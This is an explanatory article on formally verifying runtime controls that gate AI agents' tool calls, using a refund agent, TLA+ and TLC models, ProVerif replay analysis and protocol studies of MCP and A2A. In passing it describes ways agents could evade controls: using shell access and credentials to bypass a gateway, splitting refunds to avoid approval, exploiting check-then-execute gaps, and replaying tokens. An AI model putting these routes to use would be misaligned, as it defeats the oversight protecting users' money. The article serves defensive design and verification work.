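# Formal verification of runtime agent controls with TLA+, ProVerif and ProVe: the proofs and their latency cost

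## What are runtime agent controls, and what do TLA+, ProVerif and ProVe check?

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and other software carries them out. In most current agents, a language model takes a request and outputs a structured message that names a tool, such as one for looking up an account or sending money, and gives the tool's arguments. A runtime control is software that allows, delays or blocks such an action before it takes effect. Companies already sell these controls. In March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released one to all its customers, a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and checks each request against a set of policies (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

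Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its stated requirements. It covers all possible behaviors "within a defined model", according to the software consultancy Thoughtworks, whereas ordinary testing tries only selected scenarios. TLA+ is a language for describing the design of a system, such as a runtime control, so that tools can check it. ProVerif checks cryptographic protocols, including those that carry permissions between agents. ProVe checks neural networks that choose actions directly. Developers normally use all three before deploying the agent, while the runtime control has to run on every action.

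### One payment, from proposal to effect

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund. The model proposes a call to a refund tool with an amount filled in. Before any money moves, the runtime control intercepts the call at what is known as the enforcement point. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* builds almost exactly this system. Its policy, the set of rules the control applies, has one condition, that the amount must be below $1,000. The gateway, which enforces the policy, denies everything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. A $500 request therefore reaches the function that processes the refund, while the gateway blocks a $2,000 request regardless of what the customer wrote or how the model came to propose it.

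The tutorial turns off authentication for simplicity, so its gateway cannot identify the caller. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* adds identity in an example that allows only a user named John to process refunds, and only up to a limit. Cedar is the language AWS customers use to write these rules. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so John cannot refund exactly $500. A proof that the gateway applies the rule faithfully would not reveal this error. To find it, someone would have to write down the requirement separately and compare the rule with it.

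Identity gets harder when agents act for people who act for other people. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of a bank's agent working for a service representative who is working for a customer. The agent's effective authority is K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ K₃, the intersection of the sets of things that the customer, the representative and the agent may each do. An agent serving customer A therefore cannot access customer B's account, because customer A has no authority over it.

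*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" for everything a party may access or bring about, and "permission" for one specific allowed operation. An "approval" is an explicit confirmation from a user or reviewer that lets a sensitive operation proceed. For example, an agent may have permission to use the refund tool and still need approval for a particular refund.

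The $1,000 rule applies only to the amount in the current request, so three refunds of $900 all pass, although a single refund of $2,700 would fail. To catch such a series, the control has to check a state store, the memory or database that records what the agent has already done and what it may still do. Tallam gives a more serious example, in which the agent reads a customer's account and then changes the payee. Either step may be fine alone, but together they can redirect the customer's money. Tallam argues that standard policy engines are insufficient for agents because they evaluate each request independently.

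A runtime control may also require human approval. Tallam's architecture requires it before a bank transfer commits, because it treats an executed transfer as something nobody can quietly reverse. It ties approval to the power to pay out value rather than to a particular tool, so an agent cannot avoid review by issuing several small credits instead of one large refund. This causes more interruptions, and Tallam concedes that too many of them degrade the service the agent was meant to improve.

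If a control marks an approval as used only after the tool runs, two calls arriving close together can both pass on that one approval. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization system for language-model agents, avoids this by marking the approval as used and deducting from any quota before the tool runs. Its decision code consists of functions whose properties the developers proved beforehand in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The guarantee covers the existence and use of the approval, but Agenra does not check whether the reviewer was right to give it.

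### The reference monitor

The idea behind all this is over fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs of their own. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements the monitor must meet three requirements:

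- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson found that a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer, failed these criteria. It checked the memory references of user programs, but its operating system suspended most of that checking when it acted on a user's behalf. The operating system could not itself count as the monitor, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

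The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor corresponds to complete mediation, the security principle that no action can take effect without passing the control. For the refund agent, meeting this requirement depends partly on who holds the credentials. If the agent can also run shell commands and has the password to the payment service, it can bypass the gateway and its $1,000 rule. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey therefore keep the credentials with an intermediary and never show them to the agent.

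Complete mediation is harder for agents than it was for shared computers. Zhou and Zhang note that one action can set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services, and that some of those effects arrive late. For example, a queued message can be sent after its approval has expired, and a retry can repeat a payment when nobody knows whether the first attempt went through. Tallam proposes placing the control at seven points in the agent's loop, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Tallam notes that most existing systems intervene mainly where the tool call leaves the system, which is the last point where an action can be blocked without having to undo anything.

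Anderson asked that anyone certifying a system first have a proof that its model is secure and a demonstration that its implementation corresponds to the model. A TLA+ proof about a runtime control supplies the first, but the second takes separate work.

### Safety and liveness

One might want to prove two kinds of properties about the refund agent. "No refund goes out without an unused approval" is a safety property because it rules out something bad. "Every approved refund is eventually paid or refused" is a liveness property because it requires something good to happen. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) credit this informal distinction to Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who created TLA+, and define it exactly.

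They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such sequences. If a run stops, its last state repeats forever. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P. For example, once the unapproved refund has gone out, nothing later makes the run acceptable. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P. However long the customer has waited, the refund might still arrive, so no finite record can show a violation.

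Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "each approved refund is paid exactly once" combines "never more than once" (safety) with "eventually at least once" (liveness). The two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. Liveness proofs typically use a quantity that falls as the system makes progress and cannot fall forever.

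A security control needs liveness properties as well as safety properties, because a control that blocked everything would still be safe. The newsletter Computer Things makes the general point that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Safety and liveness can also conflict. Using up an approval before the tool runs prevents double payment, but if the payment service then fails and the design has no way to recover, the approval is gone and the customer hasn't received the money. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, a control that takes a week to release each refund can satisfy the liveness property above. A proof of liveness therefore doesn't show that the control is fast enough to use.

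### Percentiles, and three different costs

Decision latency is the time a control takes to reach a verdict, excluding the time spent carrying out the action. Engineers usually report it in percentiles. Half of all requests get a verdict within the p50, or median, time, 95 percent within the p95 time, and 99 percent within the p99 time.

Average latency hides how slow the slowest requests are. In an example from Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5 percent of requests take 20 times as long. If those are the only two speeds, the average is about 98 milliseconds, which matches neither. The p50 is 50 milliseconds and the p99 is one second. Slow requests affect agents more than most software because agents make many calls in a row. If slow requests occur independently, a task with 20 calls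 has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one delay beyond the p99.

Still, decision latency is only one of three costs that the phrase "the cost of verification" can refer to.

One is the time it takes to complete a proof. Thoughtworks describes formal verification as expensive and slow, especially for large systems, but says coding agents are beginning to make it easier. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), for example, presents TILAPIA, an environment in which coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code write TLA+ proofs, try out candidate invariants and use counterexamples to repair them. The completed proofs include one that establishes seven properties of a 402-line specification. The time spent on such a proof does not add to the time a customer waits for a refund.

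Another latency figure is the time taken by one runtime decision. Tallam measured this at single-digit microseconds for the core of a policy engine, compared with roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds for a typical agent action. The measurement covers only the engine's core, running beside the agent. It also does not show how fast a formally verified control would be, because Tallam argues for the architecture's main guarantees informally, without proving them.

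Users notice the delay added to the whole task. Suppose a task has 30 actions and each decision takes 5 microseconds. The decisions add 0.15 milliseconds in total. If each action also needs a fresh short-lived credential, which Tallam puts at tens of milliseconds, the credentials add 0.9 seconds at 30 milliseconds each. If a single refund has to wait five minutes for a manager, that adds 300 seconds, far more than the other two delays. So a control can make each decision quickly and still slow the task down badly. A proof that took a month to complete may add no delay when the task runs.

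### What each tool takes in and gives back

ProVe and ProVerif are different tools, and although both are relevant to agents, they rarely apply to the same part of one. ProVe, short for Property Verifier, checks trained neural networks, not protocols. *Formal verification of neural networks for safety-critical tasks in deep reinforcement learning* (2021) introduced it and tested it on robot navigation, robot arms and a standard aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. When people mention "ProVe" beside TLA+ in a discussion of protocols, they most likely mean ProVerif.

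Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+* describes TLA+ as a language for modeling software "above the code level", so a TLA+ description of the refund gateway contains requests, approvals and payments but no Python. Separate programs do the checking. Engineers mostly use the model checker TLC, which visits every reachable state of a finite model. Another program, TLAPS, mechanically checks proofs written in TLA+, according to *TLA+ Tools*. It can establish a property without fixing the number of agents or payments.

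ProVerif users describe a protocol's messages in a small formal language with built-in cryptography, and the tool can prove secrecy and authentication for any number of sessions (*Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif*). Blanchet (2011), in *Automatic Verification of Cryptographic Protocols in the Formal Model*, gives its two outcomes as "The property is true" and "Potential attack". The attacks are called potential because some of those ProVerif reports cannot happen.

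| Program | What it takes in | What it returns | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLC | A TLA+ model of fixed size and a property | No violation found, or a counterexample: a sequence of steps that breaks the property | Before deployment |
| TLAPS | A TLA+ model, a property and a written proof | Acceptance, or the proof steps it could not verify | Before deployment |
| ProVerif | A protocol and a property such as secrecy | Property true, or a potential attack | Before deployment |
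| ProVe | A trained neural network and a rule about its behavior | A violation rate: how much of the input range leads to a forbidden output | After training, before deployment |
| Runtime control | A proposed action, the policy and the state store | Allow, delay or block | On every action |

For the refund agent, ProVerif checks whether an attacker on the network could forge the manager's approval, while TLA+ checks whether the gateway could accept a genuine approval twice. A system can pass either check and fail the other. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) similarly argues that classical protocol verification is strong on secrecy, authentication and channel integrity, but that agents also raise questions about delegated authority and about what the software at each end does with a message. It therefore uses TLA+ to analyze five agent protocols, including the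 Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools.

ProVe is of little use for the refund agent, whose decisions come from a language model reading free text. It suits networks with a modest number of numerical inputs, such as a robot's distance sensors. For such a network, one can state a rule like "with an obstacle close on the left, do not turn left" and measure how much of the input range makes the network break it.

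## How does TLA+ check the design of a runtime control?

A TLA+ model of a runtime control begins with a list of variables, such as whether a permission is still valid. A state gives each variable a value, and a step is a pair of consecutive states. The model describes every run the system could have. On the Microsoft Research website, Lamport warns that no model describes a real system with complete accuracy.

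The designer writes two formulas. Init describes the states in which the system may start. Next describes the steps it may take, by relating each variable's old value to its new one. A prime marks the new value, so phase' = "executed" means that phase has the value "executed" after the step. Together they give the usual form of a TLA+ specification:

Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

Here □ means "always" and vars is the list of all variables. The brackets and subscript also permit steps that leave every variable unchanged. In words, the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, and every step either satisfies Next or changes nothing.

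A system that never takes a step also satisfies this formula. To prove liveness, designers therefore add a fairness condition, such as requiring that a step eventually occur if it stays possible forever.

### A permission that someone can revoke

Suppose a manager permits the shop's support agent to issue one refund and can withdraw that permission at any moment. No refund should go out after the manager has withdrawn it. Three variables are enough to model this:

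- permission is "granted" or "revoked".
- phase is "idle", "approved" or "executed".
- late is TRUE if the refund went out after the revocation, and FALSE otherwise.

The model needs the variable `late` to record whether the refund came before or after the revocation. An invariant applies to one state at a time, and a state with an executed refund and a revoked permission is harmless if the refund went out first.

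In this version, the control checks the permission in one step and the gateway executes the refund in another:

```
Init    ≜ permission = "granted" ∧ phase = "idle" ∧ late = FALSE

Revoke  ≜ permission = "granted" ∧ permission' = "revoked"
          ∧ phase' = phase ∧ late' = late

Approve ≜ phase = "idle" ∧ permission = "granted"
          ∧ phase' = "approved"
          ∧ permission' = permission ∧ late' = late

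Execute ≜ phase = "approved" ∧ phase' = "executed"
          ∧ late' = (permission = "revoked")
          ∧ permission' = permission

Next    ≜ Revoke ∨ Approve ∨ Execute
```

The invariant is late = FALSE. The variables have 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of values, of which the system can reach seven:

| State | permission | phase | late | Steps that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | granted | idle | FALSE | none (start) |
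| 2 | revoked | idle | FALSE | revoke |
| 3 | granted | approved | FALSE | approve |
| 4 | revoked | approved | FALSE | approve, revoke |
| 5 | granted | executed | FALSE | approve, execute |
| 6 | revoked | executed | FALSE | approve, execute, revoke |
| 7 | revoked | executed | TRUE | approve, revoke, execute |

The failure occurs in state 7, where the gateway pays the refund using an old approval. The approval was correct when the control gave it, but the manager withdrew the permission before the gateway paid.

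Now suppose the control checks and executes in one step, so a single action replaces Approve and Execute. This action requires phase = "idle" and permission = "granted", and it sets phase to "executed". Only states 1, 2, 5 and 6 remain, and late is FALSE in all four.

### How TLC searches

TLC records every state it has found and keeps a queue of states whose next steps it has not examined, as Yu, Manolios and Lamport explained in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (1999). It takes the first state from the queue and generates every state that Next allows after it. It skips those already recorded, checks the invariant in the others and adds them to the queue. Once the queue is empty, TLC has visited every reachable state.

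In the two-step version, TLC starts with state 1, from which Revoke leads to state 2 and Approve to state 3. No step is possible from state 2. State 3 leads to states 4 and 5, and the only possible step from state 4 is Execute, which produces state 7. TLC stops there, possibly without having visited state 6. Each recorded state has a pointer to the state before it, so TLC can follow the pointers back and print the counterexample: approve, revoke, execute. TLC searches the states in order of distance from the start, so no shorter counterexample exists. Yu and colleagues guaranteed this only when TLC runs on a single thread.

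TLC normally reports a deadlock when it finds a state with no possible next step. State 2 is such a state, but it is a legitimate ending because the manager withdrew the permission before the agent used it. The user therefore first has to turn deadlock detection off.

To save memory, the record holds a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two different states share a fingerprint, TLC skips one of them. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, a run with 219 million states has roughly a 0.13 percent chance of at least one such collision. An exhaustive run is therefore very strong evidence about the model, but slightly short of a proof.

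### Closing the gap

One repair is to check the permission again inside the execution step, by adding the condition permission = "granted" to Execute. This removes state 7 and leaves six states. The control now looks up the permission twice, once to approve the refund and once to execute it. If the permission is stored in a remote state store, the second lookup adds another trip over the network before every action. Steps in this model have no duration, so TLC can't show how long that takes.

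The repair also leaves the refund stuck in state 4, where it has an approval but no permission, so it can be neither paid nor refused. The invariant holds, but the property "every approved refund is eventually paid or refused" now fails. The design needs a step that refuses such refunds and a fairness condition that ensures the step eventually happens.

Alternatively, Revoke could cancel any pending approval by setting phase back to "idle". Execution then needs no second lookup. But Revoke has to cancel every pending approval in the same step, which is difficult if several gateways hold their own approvals.

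A TLA+ step is indivisible because the designer wrote it that way, whereas code that reads a permission and then sends a refund performs two operations. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves more generally that if other processes can change the relevant state between check and execution, some run will execute a forbidden action. A better policy doesn't help, because the policy's answer was correct at the time of the check. Another check just before execution helps only if that check and the execution form one indivisible step, for example inside a lock or a database transaction.

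The proof expresses the approve, revoke, execute sequence in general notation, and it depends mainly on the assumption that interruptions can come at the worst moment. Fernandez says the result is conditional and doesn't apply where nothing runs concurrently. The classification of existing systems is perhaps more useful. Fernandez counts Cedar, the language of the $1,000 refund rule, as split because Cedar only returns a decision and other software carries out the operation. Fernandez's own Agent Control Protocol joins the two with a single-use token. Human review has the same problem as split systems because the state may have changed by the time the manager answers, so the system has to check again as it executes. Fernandez accepts that split systems have valid uses, such as where lower latency matters, as long as nobody expects a universal guarantee from them.

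Revocation is only one of the changes that can happen after approval. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a dispatcher that passes every cancellation test but fails every test in which someone changes the action's target in the meantime. In the refund example, the customer's order might change after the manager approves the refund. The model above has no variable for the order, so TLC would not find this failure.

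### State explosion and bounded models

The refund model is tiny because it contains one permission and one refund. *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta* (Konnov, Kuppe and Merz, 2022) shows how the number of states grows with the size of a model. Its example is a group of computers that send each other work and need to detect when all of it is finished. Each computer is active or inactive and has zero to three waiting messages, so it has 2 × 4 = 8 possible situations. Four computers have 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, plus one state in which the system has detected the end, and TLC finds exactly 4,097 states. With six computers, it finds 262,145.

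This growth is called state explosion. Ten independent copies of the six-state refund design have 6¹⁰ states, or about 60 million. If the copies are interchangeable, only the number of copies in each state matters, and the total falls to 3,003. TLC can use such symmetries if the user declares them, but real designs are rarely so regular. Konnov and colleagues modeled an algorithm that detects when a group of computers has finished its work. With three computers, the model had 1.3 million states and took 42 seconds to check on a desktop machine. With four, it had 219 million states and took about 50 minutes, and they considered checking six hopeless.

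TLC users therefore work with bounded models. They fix quantities such as the number of agents and permissions, and limit anything that could grow forever, such as a message queue. If TLC finds no violation, that result covers only systems within those limits. Konnov and colleagues report that small models usually reveal errors, because TLC also checks combinations that would rarely occur in practice. Yet one error they planted in their algorithm appears with four computers but not with three.

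Lamport, Matthews and colleagues describe a more worrying case from industry in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*. While checking how a multiprocessor computer keeps its copies of memory consistent, they wrote a proof by hand and found a mistake in one table entry. The simplest run that showed the mistake involved four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. They believed that a model large enough to contain it would have had too many states for any model checker to search exhaustively.

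When an exhaustive search would take too long, TLC can check random runs instead. Konnov and colleagues introduced six bugs into their algorithm and set the number of computers to seven. Random runs lasting two or three seconds found each bug more often than not. A random search cannot prove that the design is correct, but it is fast enough to repeat every time the designer saves the file.

### Proofs for any size

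TLAPS doesn't visit states at all, so their number doesn't matter. To show that a property always holds, the user finds a statement Inv and proves three things:

1. Init ⇒ Inv: the statement is true at the start.
2. Inv ∧ [Next]_vars ⇒ Inv': every permitted step keeps it true.
3. Inv ⇒ the property.

For the refund design that checks twice, late = FALSE can serve as Inv. It is true at the start, and Revoke and Approve don't change late. Execute would set late to TRUE only if the permission had been revoked, and its new condition prevents it from running in that case. The same argument works for any number of independent permissions.

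In the design where Revoke cancels pending approvals, condition 2 fails at first, because state 4 satisfies late = FALSE and Execute would lead from there to state 7. The design can never reach state 4, but the proof has to establish that. The user can do so by adding "if phase is approved, then permission is granted" to Inv, after which all three conditions hold. The original two-step version can reach state 4, so no choice of Inv would work.

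Finding such additions is usually the hard part, but Konnov and colleagues could take the invariant for their algorithm from a note by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Proving it took one person-day and about 230 lines. The rest of the safety proof took half a day, and the liveness proof took less than a day. They assumed some elementary facts about sums because TLAPS had no library for them.

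Apalache falls between TLC and TLAPS. It turns the conditions into formulas for an SMT solver, which decides whether any values make a logical formula true. Apalache still checks a system of fixed size, but it doesn't have to follow whole runs because it checks a single step from any state that satisfies Inv. For the simple model of finished work, it checked a system of 100 computers in 20 seconds.

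A TLAPS user breaks a proof into small steps, which TLAPS passes to automatic provers. *Verifying Safety Properties With the TLA+ Proof System* (2010) argues that a wrong or incomplete specification is far more likely to cause a system error than a bug that makes TLAPS accept a bad proof. That seems right for runtime controls. If the specification models the check and the execution as one step but the code performs them as two, the proof can be valid and still not apply to the code.

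| | TLC | TLAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Every reachable state within fixed limits | Every size the specification allows |
| Main cost | Computing time and storage, which grow with the number of states | Human or AI effort to find Inv and write the proof |
| If the design is wrong | Prints a counterexample | Leaves a proof step unverified, often without showing why |

People tend to start with TLC and write a proof only once it stops finding errors. Even this can be difficult. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many AWS engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS therefore also uses P, a language in which engineers describe a system as machines that exchange messages. Although a checked design can add latency to a running system, modeling helped AWS improve speed as well as correctness. AWS described a database's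 commit protocol in P and TLA+ and found a way to cut it from two network round trips to one and a half without giving up any safety property.

### From protocol documents to counterexamples

The refund model took only a few lines because its rules were clear from the start. The protocols that connect real agents are described in long English documents, which someone has to translate into Init and Next. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026) did this for five protocols, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to delegate tasks to one another.

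Zheng and Zhang first extracted all 37 clauses that affect behavior or security in eight MCP documents. For each clause they recorded who acts, under what conditions, and whether the text uses "must", "should" or "may". They then recorded the possible steps in a structured format, and a program translated them into TLA+. Preconditions became conditions on a step, and changes became primed variables. The models distinguish three kinds of step: those the protocol permits, accidents such as an expiring token, and actions by an attacker. A counterexample therefore shows whether the failure needed an attacker.

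Zheng and Zhang used 11 security principles as invariants. One is that agent A can delegate only capabilities it originally received (delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]). TLC checked each invariant in a separate run, since it would otherwise stop at the first violation. The models were small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. Of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, 33 failed. Zheng and Zhang also built five models in which two protocols, or two copies of one, share a connecting program. In these models, 20 of 21 invariants failed.

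In June 2026, the two researchers and three colleagues extended this work in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*. Their tool, AgentThread, handles ambiguous clauses by including each reading as an alternative step, so that TLC tries them all. They also limited every run to 12 operations. Some of the results:

| Model | Other limits | Invariants violated | Time per violated check |
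|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 3 sessions, 3 tools, 8 messages | 7 of 9 | Under 3 minutes |
| A2A | 4 agents, 3 capabilities, 8 messages | 4 of 6 | Under 5 minutes |
| MCP joined to A2A | 2 sessions, 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 8 messages | 7 of 9 | Under 5 minutes |
| Two MCP servers in a chain | 8 messages | 5 of 7 | Under 2 minutes |

The times are short partly because TLC stops as soon as it finds a violation, so they are a poor guide to how long it would take to check a design that has none.

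Several of the failures resemble the refund example. In MCP, a session can close while its credential stays valid, and TLC reached that state without any action by an attacker. In A2A, authority can grow as agents pass it along. None of the five protocols guaranteed a complete audit record, and several did not firmly require the user's consent.

Across all five protocols, the June study reports 35 findings from 55 combinations of protocol and check. The researchers chose the checks, and many findings concern properties the protocols don't require. A2A, for example, places no limits on delegation, so unlimited delegation doesn't violate it. Only a failure to meet a "must" counts as non-compliance. One such failure was in MCP's official software library, which did not sanitize the output of tools, although MCP servers must do so.

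Across eight models of combined protocols, 30 of 43 security invariants failed. The researchers describe three recurring kinds of failure:

- Intermediaries sit where neither protocol's own checks can detect them.
- Two protocols have different rules about consent or authority, and the program connecting them settles the difference silently.
- One protocol verifies who sent a message, but this doesn't limit what the message contains or how much authority the sender can pass on.

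The share of failed checks fell from 20 of 21 to 30 of 43, but the protocols didn't necessarily improve. The June study added 12 checks of basic good behavior by the connecting program, such as not inventing a login. It doesn't report the results of those 12 separately, but if all of them held, 30 of the other 31 checks failed.

The counterexamples are solid evidence about the models, even though the models are limited in size. The passes are weaker evidence, because a larger system might still fail. Both depend on the translation from English, which is error-prone even among experts. When engineers used TLA+ on a later processor, Lamport and colleagues counted about 70 errors in the specification, most of them introduced in translation from the informal description. Zheng and Zhang therefore have a separate category for counterexamples caused by a mistake in the model rather than by the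 protocol.

### Repairing a design with counterexamples

A counterexample shows exactly how a design fails, which can help a language model repair it. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on 48 tasks in which several agents share resources and exchange messages. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each design in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+. TLC then checked for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and locks or messages left over at the end. Whenever it found a violation, the language model received the counterexample and revised the design.

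Thirty of the 48 designs passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Most of the errors were deadlocks, and some were hard to spot. In a task about writing a survey paper, TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The data analysis agent stopped work after serving each researcher once. A reviewer then sent one section back, and its researcher asked for new figures. The researcher, the reviewer and the editor all waited forever. After two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

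The final checks all took less than a minute, with a median under one second. Some of that speed came from five of the 29 repair attempts, which dealt with TLC timeouts by lowering the limit on waiting messages or simplifying how agents retry. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can remove behavior the task was supposed to include. They also reran five of the hardest designs with limits of three, five and seven messages per channel, with five minutes for each run. Four passed every time, and one ran out of time at all three limits.

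Xia and colleagues ran agents 270 times on 15 tasks to compare designs that had passed TLC with designs that had failed it. Agents got stuck in 14.1 percent of runs with the verified designs and 31.1 percent with the others. Agents can still get stuck with a verified design because the runtime control enforces only part of what TLC checked. It blocks messages and locks that the design doesn't provide for, but it doesn't enforce the order of steps, which is given only in the agents' prompts.

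In a larger comparison over all 48 tasks, runs with this control took 93 seconds on average. Runs with the same tools and similar prompts, but without the check on messages and locks, averaged 136 seconds. The runs without the check also got stuck more than twice as often, which may explain much of the difference.

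## What does ProVerif prove about messages between agents?

In the TLA+ models of the refund agent, approvals always came from the manager. On a network, someone else might forge an approval, read it, or resend an old one. ProVerif checks whether the message design prevents these attacks.

### The Dolev–Yao attacker

ProVerif assumes an attacker who controls the whole network, known as the Dolev–Yao attacker after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. This attacker sees every message and can block, change, copy or redirect it. It can also build new messages from anything it has learned. It can't break the cryptography, so it can decrypt a message only if it has the key, and otherwise learns nothing about the content.

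ProVerif treats messages as symbolic expressions instead of strings of bits. For example, senc(m, k) stands for the message m encrypted with the key k. The model does not cover weaknesses in the encryption algorithm itself or badly generated random numbers.

Researchers can also give the attacker extra powers. *Formal Verification of EDHOC PSK*, which analyzes a protocol for agreeing on encryption keys, considers attackers who have obtained long-term or session keys. It also considers one who can compute discrete logarithms, which would break a common method of key exchange.

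These proofs cover only the messages between agents. If a malicious web page causes an agent to request a refund, the agent's message is still genuine, and a ProVerif proof about it still holds.

### From a protocol to logical clauses

Suppose the gateway sends the refund tool a permission token, d, containing the amount and the customer's bank details. The gateway and the tool share a secret key k, and the protocol has a single message:

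gateway → tool: senc(d, k)

The tool pays if the message decrypts correctly with k. The secrecy query tests whether the attacker can learn d, and the authentication query tests whether the gateway issued a token for every payment the tool makes.

ProVerif translates the protocol into Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The fact attacker(x) means that the attacker can know x. For the secrecy query, three clauses matter:

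```
1. attacker(m) ∧ attacker(y) → attacker(senc(m, y))
2. attacker(senc(m, y)) ∧ attacker(y) → attacker(m)
3. attacker(senc(d, k))
```

Clause 1 lets the attacker encrypt, and clause 2 lets the attacker decrypt with the right key. Clause 3 holds because the gateway's message crosses the network.

ProVerif now searches for a derivation of the forbidden fact, attacker(d). Clauses 2 and 3 would produce it only if the attacker also had k. The gateway never sends k, and no combination of the clauses produces attacker(k), so d stays secret. If a developer wrote k to a public log, the model would gain a fourth clause, attacker(k), and attacker(d) would follow.

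Real protocols have many more clauses. ProVerif combines them to derive new ones until it can derive no more, and then checks whether the forbidden fact follows. Bruno Blanchet, ProVerif's main developer, covers the method in detail in *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif*.

A ProVerif derivation can use the same clause any number of times, so the result covers a gateway that sends any number of tokens, whereas TLC needs a fixed limit. But this also means ProVerif largely does not track how often something happens, so it can report attacks that could never occur.

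For example, suppose a gateway holds a secret code in two halves. It reveals whichever half the first requester asks for, then shuts down, so no attacker can get both. But the translation has one clause for each half, and using one doesn't disable the other, so ProVerif derives the whole code. It then tries to turn the derivation into a real sequence of messages. This fails, so ProVerif reports that it can't prove the code stays secret.

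These mistakes are on the cautious side. If ProVerif reports that a property is true, the property holds in the model.

ProVerif may also never finish, because on some protocols it keeps producing new clauses. The user then has to simplify the model or help with the proof. Secrecy is undecidable when the number of sessions and the size of messages have no limit, so no program can give the right answer for every protocol.

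### Stopping a replay

For the authentication query, the user marks two events in the model: issued(d), when the gateway sends a token, and paid(d), when the tool accepts it. *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008) distinguishes two ways of connecting such events:

- Non-injective: if the tool paid d, the gateway issued d at least once.
- Injective: if the tool paid d some number of times, the gateway issued it at least that many times.

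The one-message protocol satisfies the first property. Without k, the attacker can't create a message that the tool will accept, so every accepted message originally came from the gateway. The protocol fails the second property because the attacker can copy the encrypted message and deliver it twice, which makes the tool refund the customer twice on one permission. The secrecy proof remains correct because the attacker never needs to read the token.

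A fresh random value, called a nonce, fixes this. The tool picks a new value n for each payment and sends it first:

tool → gateway: n

gateway → tool: senc((n, d), k)

The tool pays only if the reply contains the n it has just sent, and it accepts each n only once. An old message contains an old n, so the tool rejects it. Every payment now needs its own message from the gateway, so the injective property holds. The attacker can read n on its way to the gateway, but still doesn't have k, so d remains secret.

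This protection adds latency because the tool now has to wait for a full round trip rather than a single message. The gateway could instead number its tokens, and the tool could remember which numbers it had already accepted. That would save a message but require a lookup in a state store, and ProVerif is less good at reasoning about stored data that changes.

Even with the nonce, the gateway could issue two tokens for the same refund. Two tokens and two payments satisfy the injective property, so TLA+ is the right tool for finding this error.

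Replay is a problem in real agent systems too. *A Symbolic Analysis of Agent Evidence Packages* uses Tamarin, another verifier that assumes a Dolev–Yao attacker, to examine signed records of what an agent did and who authorized it. Several properties hold, including authentication of the agent and the signer. But a receiver that keeps no record of earlier packages can accept the same one twice. This is harmless if the receiver only inspects the package again, but not if accepting it triggers another action.

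### SAGA: tokens between agents

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people decide which agents may contact their own. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of people and agents and helps enforce those decisions.

People register with an email address, a passphrase and a certificate for their signing key. An outside identity service confirms that they are human, so that agents can't sign up more agents by themselves. To register each agent, they then create a long-term key pair and a batch of one-time key pairs, and sign the public keys together with the agent's network address. The Provider checks the signatures, stores the record and also signs it. The private keys stay with the agent.

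Each agent also has a contact policy that lists who may contact it and how many of its one-time keys they may collect. When several rules match, the most specific one applies. In one example, Alice's calendar agent matches three rules, which allow 15, 10 and 25 keys. The 15-key rule applies because it names the agent exactly.

Suppose agent B wants to use agent A:

1. B asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks A's contact policy, gives B one of A's one-time keys and deducts it from B's allowance.
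2. B connects to A directly and presents the key.
3. A and B compute a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. If a is the secret half of A's one-time key and b is the secret half of B's long-term key, the public halves are gᵃ and gᵇ. A computes (gᵇ)ᵃ and B computes (gᵃ)ᵇ, which are equal.
4. A creates an access token containing a random value, the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and B's public key. It encrypts the token using the shared secret and sends it to B.
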